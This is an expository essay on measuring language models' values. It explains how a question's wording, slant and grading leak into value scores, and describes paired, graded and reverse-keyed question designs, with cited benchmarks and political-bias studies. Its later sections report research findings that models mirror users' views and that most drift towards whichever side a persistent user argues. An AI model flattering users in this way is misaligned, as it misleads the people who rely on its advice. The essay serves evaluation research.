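# Separating a language model's own values from the values in the question it is asked

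## What a value score measures and how the question gets into it

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. People ask such programs about careers, marriages, laws and wars, and the replies put some values ahead of others, such as getting ahead or staying safe. A value evaluation is an attempt to measure which values a model's answers favour, and how strongly. Researchers want this measurement to find models that don't behave as their makers intended and to compare the cultural leanings of models from different countries, among other purposes.

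Evaluators cannot observe a model's values directly, so they have to ask it questions, which introduce values of their own. For example, "Should people overwork for higher pay?" brings up success and money. The question values are those that the question brings up or favours. The expressed values are those that a grader finds in the model's answer, whatever their source. A value score is based on expressed values, so how safely it can be read as a fact about the model depends on how much the question's values have influenced the answer.

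### From a question to a score

Many evaluators take their list of values from psychology. The list they use most in the work described here comes from Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, who defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He distinguishes ten:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge
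- hedonism: pleasure for oneself
- achievement: personal success by social standards
- power: status, and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint of impulses that might upset others or break norms
- tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion
- benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

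The ten values are arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive (achievement and power both seek social esteem), and values on opposite sides conflict. The circle has two axes, self-enhancement against self-transcendence and openness to change against conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The overwork question involves values from several parts of the circle. Working long hours for more money serves achievement and power, but it works somewhat against benevolence (towards the family at home) and hedonism, and perhaps against security if the worker's health fails.

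Some evaluators give the model a questionnaire from psychology. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models short portraits of fictional people and asked them to rate from 1 to 6 how much each person was "like you". Other evaluators let the model answer in its own words and then grade the text. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025) prefer this method in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, arguing that a questionnaire mostly tests whether a model knows the approved answer.

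An open-ended evaluation has four steps. The evaluator picks a question, the model writes an answer, a value classifier (a model or program that reads a text and reports which values it reflects) grades the answer, and the evaluator averages the grades. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *AdAEM*, write the whole chain as one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

p(v) ≈ E_x E_y [ p(v | y) ]

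Here v is a value, x is a question from the evaluator's collection, and y is an answer that the model gives to x. The term p(v | y) is the probability that the classifier assigns to v given y. The inner E averages over the different answers the model might give to the same question, since most models' answers vary from run to run, and the outer E averages over the questions. The strength of a value in a model is therefore roughly how often the classifier finds it in the model's answers to these questions.

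The outer average is defined only once someone has chosen the questions and their proportions. Suppose a collection contains questions about pay and careers and questions about road accidents, and the classifier finds achievement in 80% of a model's answers about careers and 10% of its answers about accidents. An even mixture gives an achievement score of 0.45. If nine in ten questions concern careers, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If nine in ten concern accidents, it is 0.17. The model answers each kind of question the same way in all three cases. The score therefore describes the model together with the collection of questions, and it is incomplete without a description of that collection.

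### How question values reach the score

A question's topic is one way it can affect a value score, as in the careers and accidents example. A question about pay makes achievement relevant and tradition mostly irrelevant. Schwartz describes the same effect in people, where a job offer can activate achievement values and a car accident can activate security values. He adds that even seeing words related to a value in a puzzle makes that value more likely to be activated.

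Measuring how much weight a model gives to achievement requires questions that raise the subject, so this route is not mere contamination. Yao and colleagues deliberately favour questions that draw values out over neutral ones, such as scientific questions. Evaluators can hold the topic constant between models and report it. But it is misleading to later present a high achievement score from career questions as a general trait.

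The slant of a question is the direction in which its wording pushes the answer. "Ambitious people put in the hours. Shouldn't anyone who wants higher pay be ready to overwork?" has the same topic as the original question but pushes strongly towards yes. "Long hours wreck families. Why would anyone overwork just for higher pay?" pushes the other way. The original wording isn't neutral either, since "overwork" implies too much work and "higher pay" names a reward.

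Survey researchers have studied for decades how the wording of a question affects people's answers. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, found that changing how a question framed an issue changed the pattern of support in two of the four issue areas tested. For models, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which small changes, such as reordering the options, reversing the scale or paraphrasing the question, could produce effectively opposite profiles from the same model.

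A model may also mirror the person it is talking to, expressing in its answer the values that the user or the question expressed. Unlike the effect of wording, mirroring can change the answer even when the question stays word for word the same. If the user adds "I've always believed hard work comes first", a model that mirrors will find more to say for long hours. A related habit appears on questionnaires. The same 2026 paper describes an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a personality inventory containing both statements of a trait and statements of its opposite. The models tended to agree with both, with an agreement bias of up to 1.5 scale points, so they were taking at least part of their answers from the items. However, the experiment tested personality, the models date from 2023 or earlier, and agreeing with a printed statement is not quite the same as agreeing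 with a user.

The last way the question can affect the score is through the grader, even though the model may have done nothing wrong. Suppose the model replies to the ambitious version of the question with "Yes, within reason." A grader that sees only this answer will find no recognisable value in it, but one that also sees the question may credit the model with the question's ambition. Yao and colleagues use a grader that reads both texts, so the classifier's term in their version of the formula is F(x, y), where Duan and colleagues have p(v | y). Reading both helps because "yes" means nothing without its question, but the grader must then distinguish the model's values from the question's.

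Even when the grader can't see the question, the question's values can still affect the score, because answers repeat parts of the question. A typical model reply on overwork lays out the case for ambition, then the case for family, then a verdict. Duan and colleagues extract the separate reasons from each answer, mark the values in each reason, and combine these values into one set, regardless of whether the model supports or opposes the proposal. They focus on reasons because they believe values show more clearly there than in verdicts, which seems right. But if a model restates the user's argument for ambition in order to reject it, the grader could still mark achievement as one of the model's values.

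*STONIC* (2026) makes a general distinction between recognising a value and preferring it. One practical response is to ask the grader for two scores. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), the judge rates how far the behaviour in each answer fits a value, from 1 to 6, and how far the answer endorses that value, from −2 to +2. An answer that describes the ambitious life accurately and without approval can then score high on fit and zero on endorsement.

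### Three idealised models

Three simple, imaginary models illustrate what a score can and cannot reveal. The constant responder ignores the question's slant, the mirroring responder copies it, and the contrarian responder always opposes it. We ask each model both slanted versions of the overwork question above and record the share of answers that favour achievement. The figures are invented.

| Responder | Slanted towards long hours | Slanted against long hours | Average |
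|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (favours achievement) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mirroring | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Contrarian | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An evaluator who uses only the version slanted towards long hours gets 0.8 from both the constant responder and the mirroring one, even though the first favours achievement whatever the user says and the second has no leaning towards or against it.

That one question cannot distinguish the two responders, however carefully the evaluator asks it. The score can be written as m + b·s, where m is the model's score without any slant, b is how strongly the model follows the slant, and s is +1 for a slant towards long hours and −1 for a slant against them. The constant responder has m = 0.8 and b = 0, and the mirroring responder has m = 0.5 and b = 0.3. Both score 0.8 when the question is slanted towards long hours, so the evaluator has one equation, m + b = 0.8,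 and two unknowns. The evaluator could estimate the 0.8 very precisely by asking the question ten thousand times, but this would not determine m and b.

Adding more questions does not help either if they all lean the same way. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the standard reasoning for using many questions. Each question reflects what the evaluator wants to measure plus errors of its own, such as a confusing phrase, and averaging over many questions reduces those errors because they differ from one question to the next. This reasoning is sound, but averaging preserves whatever the questions have in common, including a shared slant.

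The second slanted version supplies the missing equation, but the evaluator still has to keep the two results separate. The mirroring and contrarian responders both average 0.5, as would a constant responder with no leaning. The difference between the columns distinguishes them, since it is +0.6 for the mirroring responder, −0.6 for the contrarian and 0 for the constant one.

### What "the model's own values" could mean

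Real models are less simple than these three, and "its own values" has at least four reasonable meanings for them, which can give four different results. Suppose a model favours achievement in 60% of its answers to a plain version of the overwork question, in 90% when the wording leans towards long hours, and in 50% when it leans against them.

One candidate is the answer to the neutral question, here 0.60. It is easy to obtain and gives every model the same starting point. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a neutral baseline this way, measuring how far circumstances shift a model from it. However, someone has to decide that the wording is neutral, which is hard, as the "overwork" example showed. People who want advice also don't usually ask in neutral words, so 0.60 may describe a situation that seldom arises.

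Another possible score is the average over a stated population of questions. If eight users in ten ask in the ambitious way and two in the weary way, the model's score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. This is the right number for anyone who wants to know what a product will tell its users. It counts mirroring as part of the model's behavior, as it should for that purpose, because an ambitious user who gets ambition echoed back has received that advice whatever produced it. But the score changes when the mix of users changes. The formula of Duan and colleagues uses the same kind of average, but their questions come from a procedure that looks for topics on which models disagree, with a term meant to keep the question's values from dominating the result. Questions chosen that way are good for telling models apart but don't represent what users ask day to day.

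The third meaning is the part that stays fixed when the slant is reversed. A simple estimate is the midpoint of the two slanted results, (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70. This meaning comes closest to the ordinary sense of the words. Schwartz's values "transcend specific actions and situations", and Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure". It is also what a developer needs to know before trying to change the model. The midpoint differs from the neutral answer here because the model's answers shift more when the question is slanted one way than the other, which the simple formula m + b·s cannot represent. A midpoint near 0.5 may mean that the model has a steady, moderate view or that it has no view, so the midpoint should be reported with the size of the swing.

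Finally, one can treat the whole pattern of response to context as the model's values, such as a score of 0.60 when the question is asked plainly, 0.90 under one push and 0.50 under the other. In the most developed version of this approach, Zhang and colleagues write the expressed value as v = C(P, E), where P is what training has left in the model's weights, E is the situation the prompt describes, and C is the step-by-step reasoning that turns the two into an answer. They varied E by describing four kinds of circumstance (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels of pressure each, for 625 combinations in all. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily with the circumstances, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly changed.

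No single score contains that information, and anyone who has to predict how a model will behave under pressure would want it. Getting it takes many queries, though, and does not produce a ranking. Rozen and colleagues give another reason to look at the pattern. With a basic prompt, the models' answers to the value questionnaire did not resemble those of a human population. The questionnaire divides Schwartz's circle into 19 values, and the correlations among them came close to the human ones when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extends the same distinction, between intrinsic and prompted values, to individual neurons.

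Survey research gives reason to doubt an assumption behind all four meanings, that there is something definite to find. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that on most political issues, most people have a mix of considerations for and against rather than a ready-made attitude. When an interviewer asks, they average over the considerations that come to mind, and recent thoughts come to mind more easily. In one Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, but the figure rose to 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The paper also describes a teacher who emphatically wanted more government spending in one interview, because of a crisis in education, and a month later wanted cuts, because government was too big.

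They argue that each of these answers still rests on a real consideration, and that an opinion has "both a central tendency and a variance". In a later essay, Zaller acknowledged that the fuller model in his 1992 book had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape. If people are like this, a language model whose answers change with the question may still have values, but the changes are a reason not to treat any one answer as the true one. The comparison is limited because a person comes to an interview with the morning's news in mind, while a language model in a new conversation has only its training and the prompt. The question may well influence its answer more than it would a person's.

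We don't need to pick one of the four meanings as the correct one. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) follows measurement theorists in treating validity as a property of the inferences people draw from a score, not of the test. So the 0.82 above is a sound forecast for one group of users even though it describes a lasting trait poorly.

### What the confusion costs

One problem is that a question's slant can create false differences between models. On the question slanted towards long hours, a constant responder that favours achievement in half of its answers scores 0.5, while the mirroring responder scores 0.8 and looks more ambitious. If the slant is reversed, the mirroring responder scores 0.2 and looks less ambitious. Giving both models the same questions does not prevent this, because it removes only the effects that the question has on both alike.

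In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international value surveys to twelve models and placed the models on a map of the world's cultures, whose axes run from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries. Another model moved by 0.11. The distance between those two models therefore depends partly on the tone the evaluator chose.

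Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much each model's answers varied across repeated runs and rewordings, and compared this noise with the spread between models on the same question. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 usable cases. This count is somewhat high because they add the two kinds of noise together instead of treating them as independent. Nine of the twelve models are also small, with at most eight billion parameters, but the noise was larger than the spread on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o, a larger model.

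The opposite error is false agreement. The clearest example is the constant and mirroring responders, which both score 0.8. Bland questions can also cause it, since nearly every model gives the approved answer to them. Yao and colleagues found that a static set of questions gave almost the same value scores to four quite different models, including DeepSeek-R1 from China and Gemini 2.0 Pro from the United States, while the questions they generated themselves separated the models. But questions chosen to bring out differences will do so, and some of the agreement may be genuine. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which compares American and Chinese models, found that their value profiles hardly changed with the language of the questionnaire (correlations of at least 0.954), and so ruled out English-only testing as the source of the similarity.

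The usual procedure for comparing models with people can overstate or understate how close a model's values are to people's, depending on the set-up. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) used the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries, and found that the prompting method and the way answers were sampled significantly affected the results.

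The worst mistake is to train a model to correct a fault it does not have. Suppose a developer tests the mirroring responder on questions that favour long hours, takes its score of 0.8 to mean that it values achievement too much, and trains it until the score falls to 0.6. If the training lowers every answer by the same amount, the model now scores 0.6 with ambitious users and 0.0 with weary ones. It still mirrors its users, and its average score has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, so the training has introduced a leaning against achievement that the model did not have before.

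The right remedy depends on where the score comes from, which can differ between values in the same model. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of shifting a small Llama model's values. Changing the prompt was enough to shift its score for achievement, but shifting power and tradition required further training.

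## Writing questions whose slant is known

When a question leans one way, as in the overwork example, evaluators cannot tell whether the answer reflects the model's position or its tendency to follow the wording. When writing questions, they therefore either try to remove the slant or write several versions of each question and record which way each one leans.

### A neutral wording

The simplest design uses one version of each question, worded as evenly as possible. This isolates the model's default, meaning what it favours without being told. The largest test of this kind is *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about [issue]", from 1.77 million prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They worded each issue in three ways, which gave 2.49 million prompts in total: neutral ("capitalism"),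 positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). For their experiments they kept 1,000 templates, sampled five answers to each prompt from eight models of 2024, and had another language model rate each answer on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con".

Real prompts have their own slants, which annotators had to remove from the templates. A request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for "a poeem" about any issue, with the spelling mistake left in. After this cleaning, the slant comes from the issue phrase, which the evaluator controls.

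With the neutral phrases, each model took one stance in at least half of its answers on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the stance was positive or negative rather than balanced. Neutral wording therefore often gets a one-sided answer, so a model's default stance is worth measuring. The published version of the study, by Röttger and colleagues (2026), extends the test to ten models and reports the same pattern.

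Neutral wording needs only one version of each question, but a phrase that seems neutral can still favor one side. Two of the issues on which GPT-4o-mini wrote most positively were "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability". Both phrases count as neutral in the dataset, but both name something that already sounds good, and few writers would take "helping the homeless" as an invitation to argue against it. Another of the issues with the most positive answers, "the reduction of carbon emissions", is described more neutrally, so the wording probably doesn't explain all of the positive answers.

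*IssueBench* is in English, and a default measured in one language may not hold in another. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) asked models to write about 60 political issues in English and Chinese, and found that the language of the prompt influenced the stance, most of all on issues related to China.

The general objection is that no wording is fully neutral. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) write in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* that in answers about complex ethical trade-offs, "a truly neutral position may not exist". The same seems true of questions, as the word "overwork" showed.

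### A pair with opposite slants

One reply to this objection is that the evaluator doesn't need a neutral wording, because a known slant can be cancelled. Suppose a grader rates how strongly each answer supports achievement, on a scale from 1 to 7. A model scores 5 when the question favours achievement and 3 when the question opposes it. With m again for the model's position and b for the pull of the slant,

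m + b = 5
m − b = 3

Adding the two lines gives 2m = 8, so half the sum of the scores, 4, estimates the position. Subtracting them gives 2b = 2, so half the difference, 1, estimates the pull. This model's position is the midpoint of the scale, and its answers shift one point towards whatever the question favours. The results for the three idealised responders are below, again with invented scores.

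| Responder | Question favours the value | Question opposes the value | Half the sum (position) | Half the difference (pull) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Mirroring | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Contrarian | 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |

This method needs twice as many questions, and it cancels only the part of the slant that changes sign between the two versions. Both versions of the overwork question contain the word "overwork". If that word lowers every answer by half a point, the model above scores 4.5 and 2.5. Half the difference is still 1, but half the sum falls from 4 to 3.5, so the evaluator reports that the model leans against achievement when one word caused the shift. The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. The evaluator no longer needs to find a neutral question but still has to check the words that the two versions share.

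The calculation also assumes that the two slants are equally strong. Suppose the favourable version has a slant of 2 units and the unfavourable version has a slant of 1. A model with a true position of 4 and a pull of 1 per unit of slant then scores 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 − 1 = 3. Half the sum is 4.5, which is half a point too high. A constant responder with the same position would still score 4, so unequal slants make the two models look different. A third, neutral version would reveal the imbalance, but only if it really were neutral, and the pair was meant to avoid the need for a neutral question.

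Röttger and colleagues matched their positive and negative wordings about as closely as English allows, by adding stock phrases such as "being a good idea" and "being a bad idea" to the neutral version. GPT-4o-mini was still consistently positive on only 167 of the 212 issues under the positive framing, but consistently negative on 197 under the negative one. Part of this gap probably comes from 25 issues about crime and hateful ideology, which a model has good reason not to praise.

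The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote purely positive texts about an issue under the neutral wording, the less often it wrote purely negative ones when asked to (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). The pull of a slant thus depends on where the model already stands, so using one value of b for every question is a simplification. A pair of questions will also understate both the model's position and the slant's pull if the model is already at 7, the top of the scale, because it cannot move up when the question favors its view.

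These prompts are also requests. Somebody who asks for an essay about capitalism being good wants that essay, and a model that writes it is doing what the user asked. Röttger and colleagues count it as a fault when a model consistently fails to express the requested stance. With prompts like these, half the difference measures obedience at least as much as mirroring. A user who asks for advice and reveals an opinion in passing is a different case, and the evaluator should decide which of the two a slanted version is meant to imitate.

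Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs without subtracting anything. The evaluation has 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories, and each pair makes the same kind of request from two opposing political perspectives. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two answers for "even-handedness", meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses. The even-handedness scores were:

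| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness, so the five-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is hard to interpret.

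Anthropic was also using its own model to grade its own models, so it had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The two models differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

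A high score on this test is weak evidence of which values a model favours. A mirroring responder that argues each side equally well would pass, as would a model that gives both users the same balanced survey, but a constant responder with a firm view would fail. The test suits a developer who wants people on both sides to get equally good help, but someone who wants to know the model's position needs the half-sum. Newer models are also approaching the maximum score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September, reports 98.3% on the same 1,350 pairs, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. The gain came from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user of a position.

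### A graded series

A pair of questions measures the pull at only one strength of slant. Suppose an evaluator writes five versions of a question, from strongly against a value to strongly for it, and a model's answers shift only when the slant is strong. The model might score 2, 4, 4, 4 and 6. The two mild versions would give a pull of 0, and the two strong versions would give a pull of 2. Only the whole series shows that the model responds to strong slants but not to mild ones. A model whose answers shift in proportion to the slant would score something like 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

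OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has a charged liberal, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative and charged conservative version. On border policy, the charged liberal version begins "Why are we funding racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), based on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

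OpenAI's models stayed close to objective on the neutral and mildly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on the charged ones, so their bias looks more like the kind that appears past a breaking point than the kind that grows in proportion to the slant. In every model family tested, charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did. The difference may come from the models, or the liberal prompts may be more provocative, and the design can't separate the two explanations. Either way, an evaluator who averaged the two charged versions as if their slants were equal and opposite would be making the mistake described above.

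OpenAI found bias to be infrequent and mild overall. The worst-case scores for its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than earlier models'. Applying the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers showed any sign of political bias. It says this is partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions. The score for charged prompts is therefore a stress test and doesn't predict how much bias appears in ordinary use.

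The 0-to-1 scale measures how much bias an answer contains but not its direction. A model that echoes liberals and conservatives equally gets the same score on liberal and conservative questions, so half the difference is zero even though the model mirrors everyone. Looking at each kind of bias separately recovers some of the lost information. A mirroring responder would roughly match amplifying the user's view, a contrarian would be closer to dismissing it, and a constant responder with a political view would show up under personal opinions. OpenAI found that personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification were the common forms of bias, while dismissal and refusal were rare.

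A series of questions takes more work to write than a pair, and it is harder to keep on one subject. In OpenAI's border series, the mildly liberal question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants, the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border, and the charged conservative one is about using the military. The answers would differ even if slant had no effect on the model. The labels also only rank the questions by slant. The step from neutral to mild may not be as large as the step from mild to charged, so an evaluator who fits a straight line through the five scores is making up the distances between the labels.

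Slant can also build up over a conversation. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a language model play three users, one undecided, one in favour and one against, on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese, and talk to 13 assistants for five turns. The user kept asking for the assistant's opinion in one condition, and argued without ever asking for it in the other. A judge then classified the assistant's last reply. The researchers counted the verdict as a position if it was the same for all three users, and as sycophancy, here meaning mirroring, if it followed the user's view.

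The median rate of mirroring was 50% when the user asked for an opinion and 79% when the user argued. Most models that seemed to hold opinions when asked ended up agreeing with whichever side the user argued. A test that uses a single slanted sentence may therefore greatly underestimate the influence of a user who keeps arguing. The design's weakness is that the simulated user improvises, so it may not argue both sides equally well. Nogueira and colleagues found that the user's skill in arguing seemed to matter only when the assistant already had an opinion.

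### Reverse-keyed items

The questionnaire version of an opposed pair uses a reverse-keyed item, which is worded against the value the scale measures, so agreeing with it lowers the score. An achievement scale might contain "Getting ahead matters a great deal to me" and "I care little about getting ahead". If answers run from 1 to 7, the evaluator subtracts the answer to the second item from 8 before averaging, so a 2 becomes a 6.

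This isolates the habit of agreeing with any statement. A model that consistently values achievement answers 6 and 2, which become 6 and 6 after reversal. A model that agrees with everything answers 6 and 6, which become 6 and 2, so its average falls to the midpoint of 4. The raw answers also show the size of the habit. They average 4 for the first model and 6 for the second, so the second is adding two points of agreement to every item. Dorner and colleagues detected agreement bias this way in the experiment described in the previous section.

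Reversing half of the items takes little extra work, but true opposites are hard to write. Someone can want to get ahead and also think that ambition ruins people, so "Ambition ruins people" is a poor reversal of an item about wanting to get ahead. Adding "not" to the original item gives a closer opposite, but a model that misses the "not" will seem inclined to agree with any statement when it has only misread this one.

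Reversing the items also doesn't detect a model that simply gives the approved answer. If the approved view is that honesty matters, such a model will agree with "Honesty matters to me" and disagree with "Honesty matters little to me", just as a model that values honesty would. The items also test agreement with a written statement, so a model can pass them and still repeat the views of a user who argues with it.

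### Producing slanted questions in bulk

Writing opposed versions by hand limits how many values an evaluation can cover. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used language models instead. They started with 3,307 values that another team had found in Claude's conversations with users, compared with Schwartz's ten, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user's question that cannot be answered without trading one value off against the other. In one example, the user wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. This request sets task adherence against business optimisation.

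The model then rewrote the question twice, once leaning "extremely" towards each value, which gave one fairly neutral version and two nudged ones. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 shared the writing. More than 410,000 scenarios remained after refusals and failed attempts were removed, and the team judged about 300,000 of these distinct enough to draw different behaviour from models.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the questions. To score the answers, Claude 4 Opus first read all three versions of a question and wrote seven sample strategies for each value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6). Claude 4 Opus or another grader could then match each real answer to the nearest strategy. The same strategies cover all three versions, so the neutral and nudged answers can share a scale, which the half-sum requires.

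More than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced it across most of the models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues were mainly looking for faults in model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. All five OpenAI models fell short of OpenAI's own specification, or left the graders unsure, on 1.1% of 1,000 random scenarios. This rose to 5.1% on scenarios where the five disagreed strongly with each other. The researchers also found that Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency.

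These profiles come from the scenarios with high disagreement, so they describe contested cases better than everyday ones. The team used the nudges to make the questions harder and more varied, and the profiles don't separate a model's position from its response to the nudge. The data could support that separation, and one later analysis fits a ranking model with a term for the nudge. But the team reduced the set to 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios partly by dropping similar questions, and nothing in that procedure ensures that the two nudged versions of a question are kept or dropped together. Nobody measured how strong the nudges were. The instruction to lean "extremely" is the same for both values, but some values are much easier to argue for than others.

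Nudging can also change the facts. One of the generated questions comes from a parent who has been offered a job running a start-up for 70 to 80 hours a week. The parent mentions a daughter who wants a football coach, a son with nightmares and a spouse in tears, and ends by asking, "Is any job really worth missing my children's childhood". This version of the overwork question has a strong slant, but the slant consists mostly of facts about the parent's situation. A sensible adviser with fixed values would advise this parent differently from a single person with no children, and that change would appear in the half-difference as a pull. To measure mirroring, the evaluator has to keep the facts the same in both versions and change only the user's attitude to them.

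Even when a question clearly favours one value, the score can be hard to interpret. Tim, the researcher behind the ranking model, considers the questions reasonable but imperfect, and gives an example that sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". A volunteer on a cold case asks how investigators recover deleted files from a suspect's wiped hard drive, in wording that favours legal justice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical details and referred the volunteer to the police's own specialists. It scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. The model may give little weight to either value, or it may have been following a rule about who should handle evidence, which may itself serve justice.

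## Labelling the values in the question and in the answer separately

An evaluator who writes a slanted question knows which way the wording is meant to push, but needs to label the question and the answer separately to find out which values passed into the answer. A value classifier might label the ambitious version of the overwork question ("Ambitious people put in the hours...") with achievement and power. If the model replies that a few years of long hours can be worthwhile as long as the worker's health holds up, the classifier might label that answer with achievement and security. The model seems to have added security itself, since the question doesn't raise it, but achievement could have come from the model, the question or both.

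### What the grader reads and how it scores

The evaluator has to decide how much text to label at once. Labelling a whole answer takes little work, but a long answer about overwork will touch on several of Schwartz's ten values, and one set of labels doesn't show which sentence expresses which value. Labelling one reason at a time does show this, but some sentences, such as "That would be a mistake", lose their meaning when taken out of the answer.

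The grader can read the answer with or without its context. In *Labels have Human Values* (2026), the grader receives a situation, a stance and an explanation together. The grading prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* mentions the situation but tells the grader to "Evaluate only the content of the response".

A grader may not follow that instruction perfectly. An evaluator can check by having it grade the same answers twice, once next to the ambitious question and once next to the weary one. Any difference in the labels comes from the grader. If it finds achievement in 70% of the answers next to the ambitious question and 55% next to the weary one, up to 15 points of apparent mirroring may come from the grader. The answers used in this check should give full reasons, not just a yes or no.

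Labels can be yes or no, or scores. The grader in *Labels have Human Values* rates each value's importance from 1 to 5, and the value counts if it gets at least 4. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* uses five labels that start at "Strongly Opposes" and pass through neutral, so they also distinguish support for a value from opposition to it.

Turning a classifier's scores into yes-or-no labels requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the results a great deal. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, tested a classifier on 14,569 sentences from news and political manifestos that experts had labelled. With the default cut-off, it found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts did. With cut-offs tuned to label single sentences as well as possible, it found 28% more. Cut-offs that assigned each value as often as the experts did brought the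 overall total to within 1% of theirs, but the totals for single languages were still off.

Comparisons between groups of texts could be wrong even when the totals were correct. One method of counting shrank the differences between manifestos and news, and another inflated them by up to 3.9 times. People wrote these texts, but comparing language models also means comparing groups of texts, and the error rate may well differ between models with different writing styles.

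### AdAEM's labelling step

Duan and colleagues ask each model for a stance (yes, no or neutral) and its three most important points, each with a short justification. They then give GPT-4o each point without the question, along with definitions of the ten values, and ask about one value at a time whether the text reflects it. Each answer therefore needs thirty yes/no judgements. They count a value as expressed in the answer if at least one of the three points reflects it.

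Here is an invented example, in which a model answers "no" to the overwork question.

| Reason | Security | Benevolence | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hours damage people's health | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Children need their parents at home | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Promotions are a poor measure of a good life | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined by OR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model gets credit for achievement, although it brought up achievement only to play it down. A stricter grader might have answered no for the third reason, but "reflects" can be read either way, and a yes/no label cannot record opposition.

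The labels also ignore the model's verdict on the proposal, which is the right way to treat the first two reasons. A model that opposes overwork because children need their parents does favour benevolence, even though its verdict is "no". The labels are misleading when a reason rejects a value rather than just the proposal. Such reasons may be less common in AdAEM than in ordinary conversation, because the model has to give its own main points. But a model that chooses "neutral" will probably give reasons from both sides and be labelled with the values of both.

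These extra values can affect the comparison between models. For each question and value, Duan and colleagues treat the models that expressed the value as having beaten those that didn't. They then turn the results into ratings using TrueSkill, a rating system for games. No model gains if they all mention achievement, but if only the even-handed models mention it, they rise in the achievement ranking because they are even-handed.

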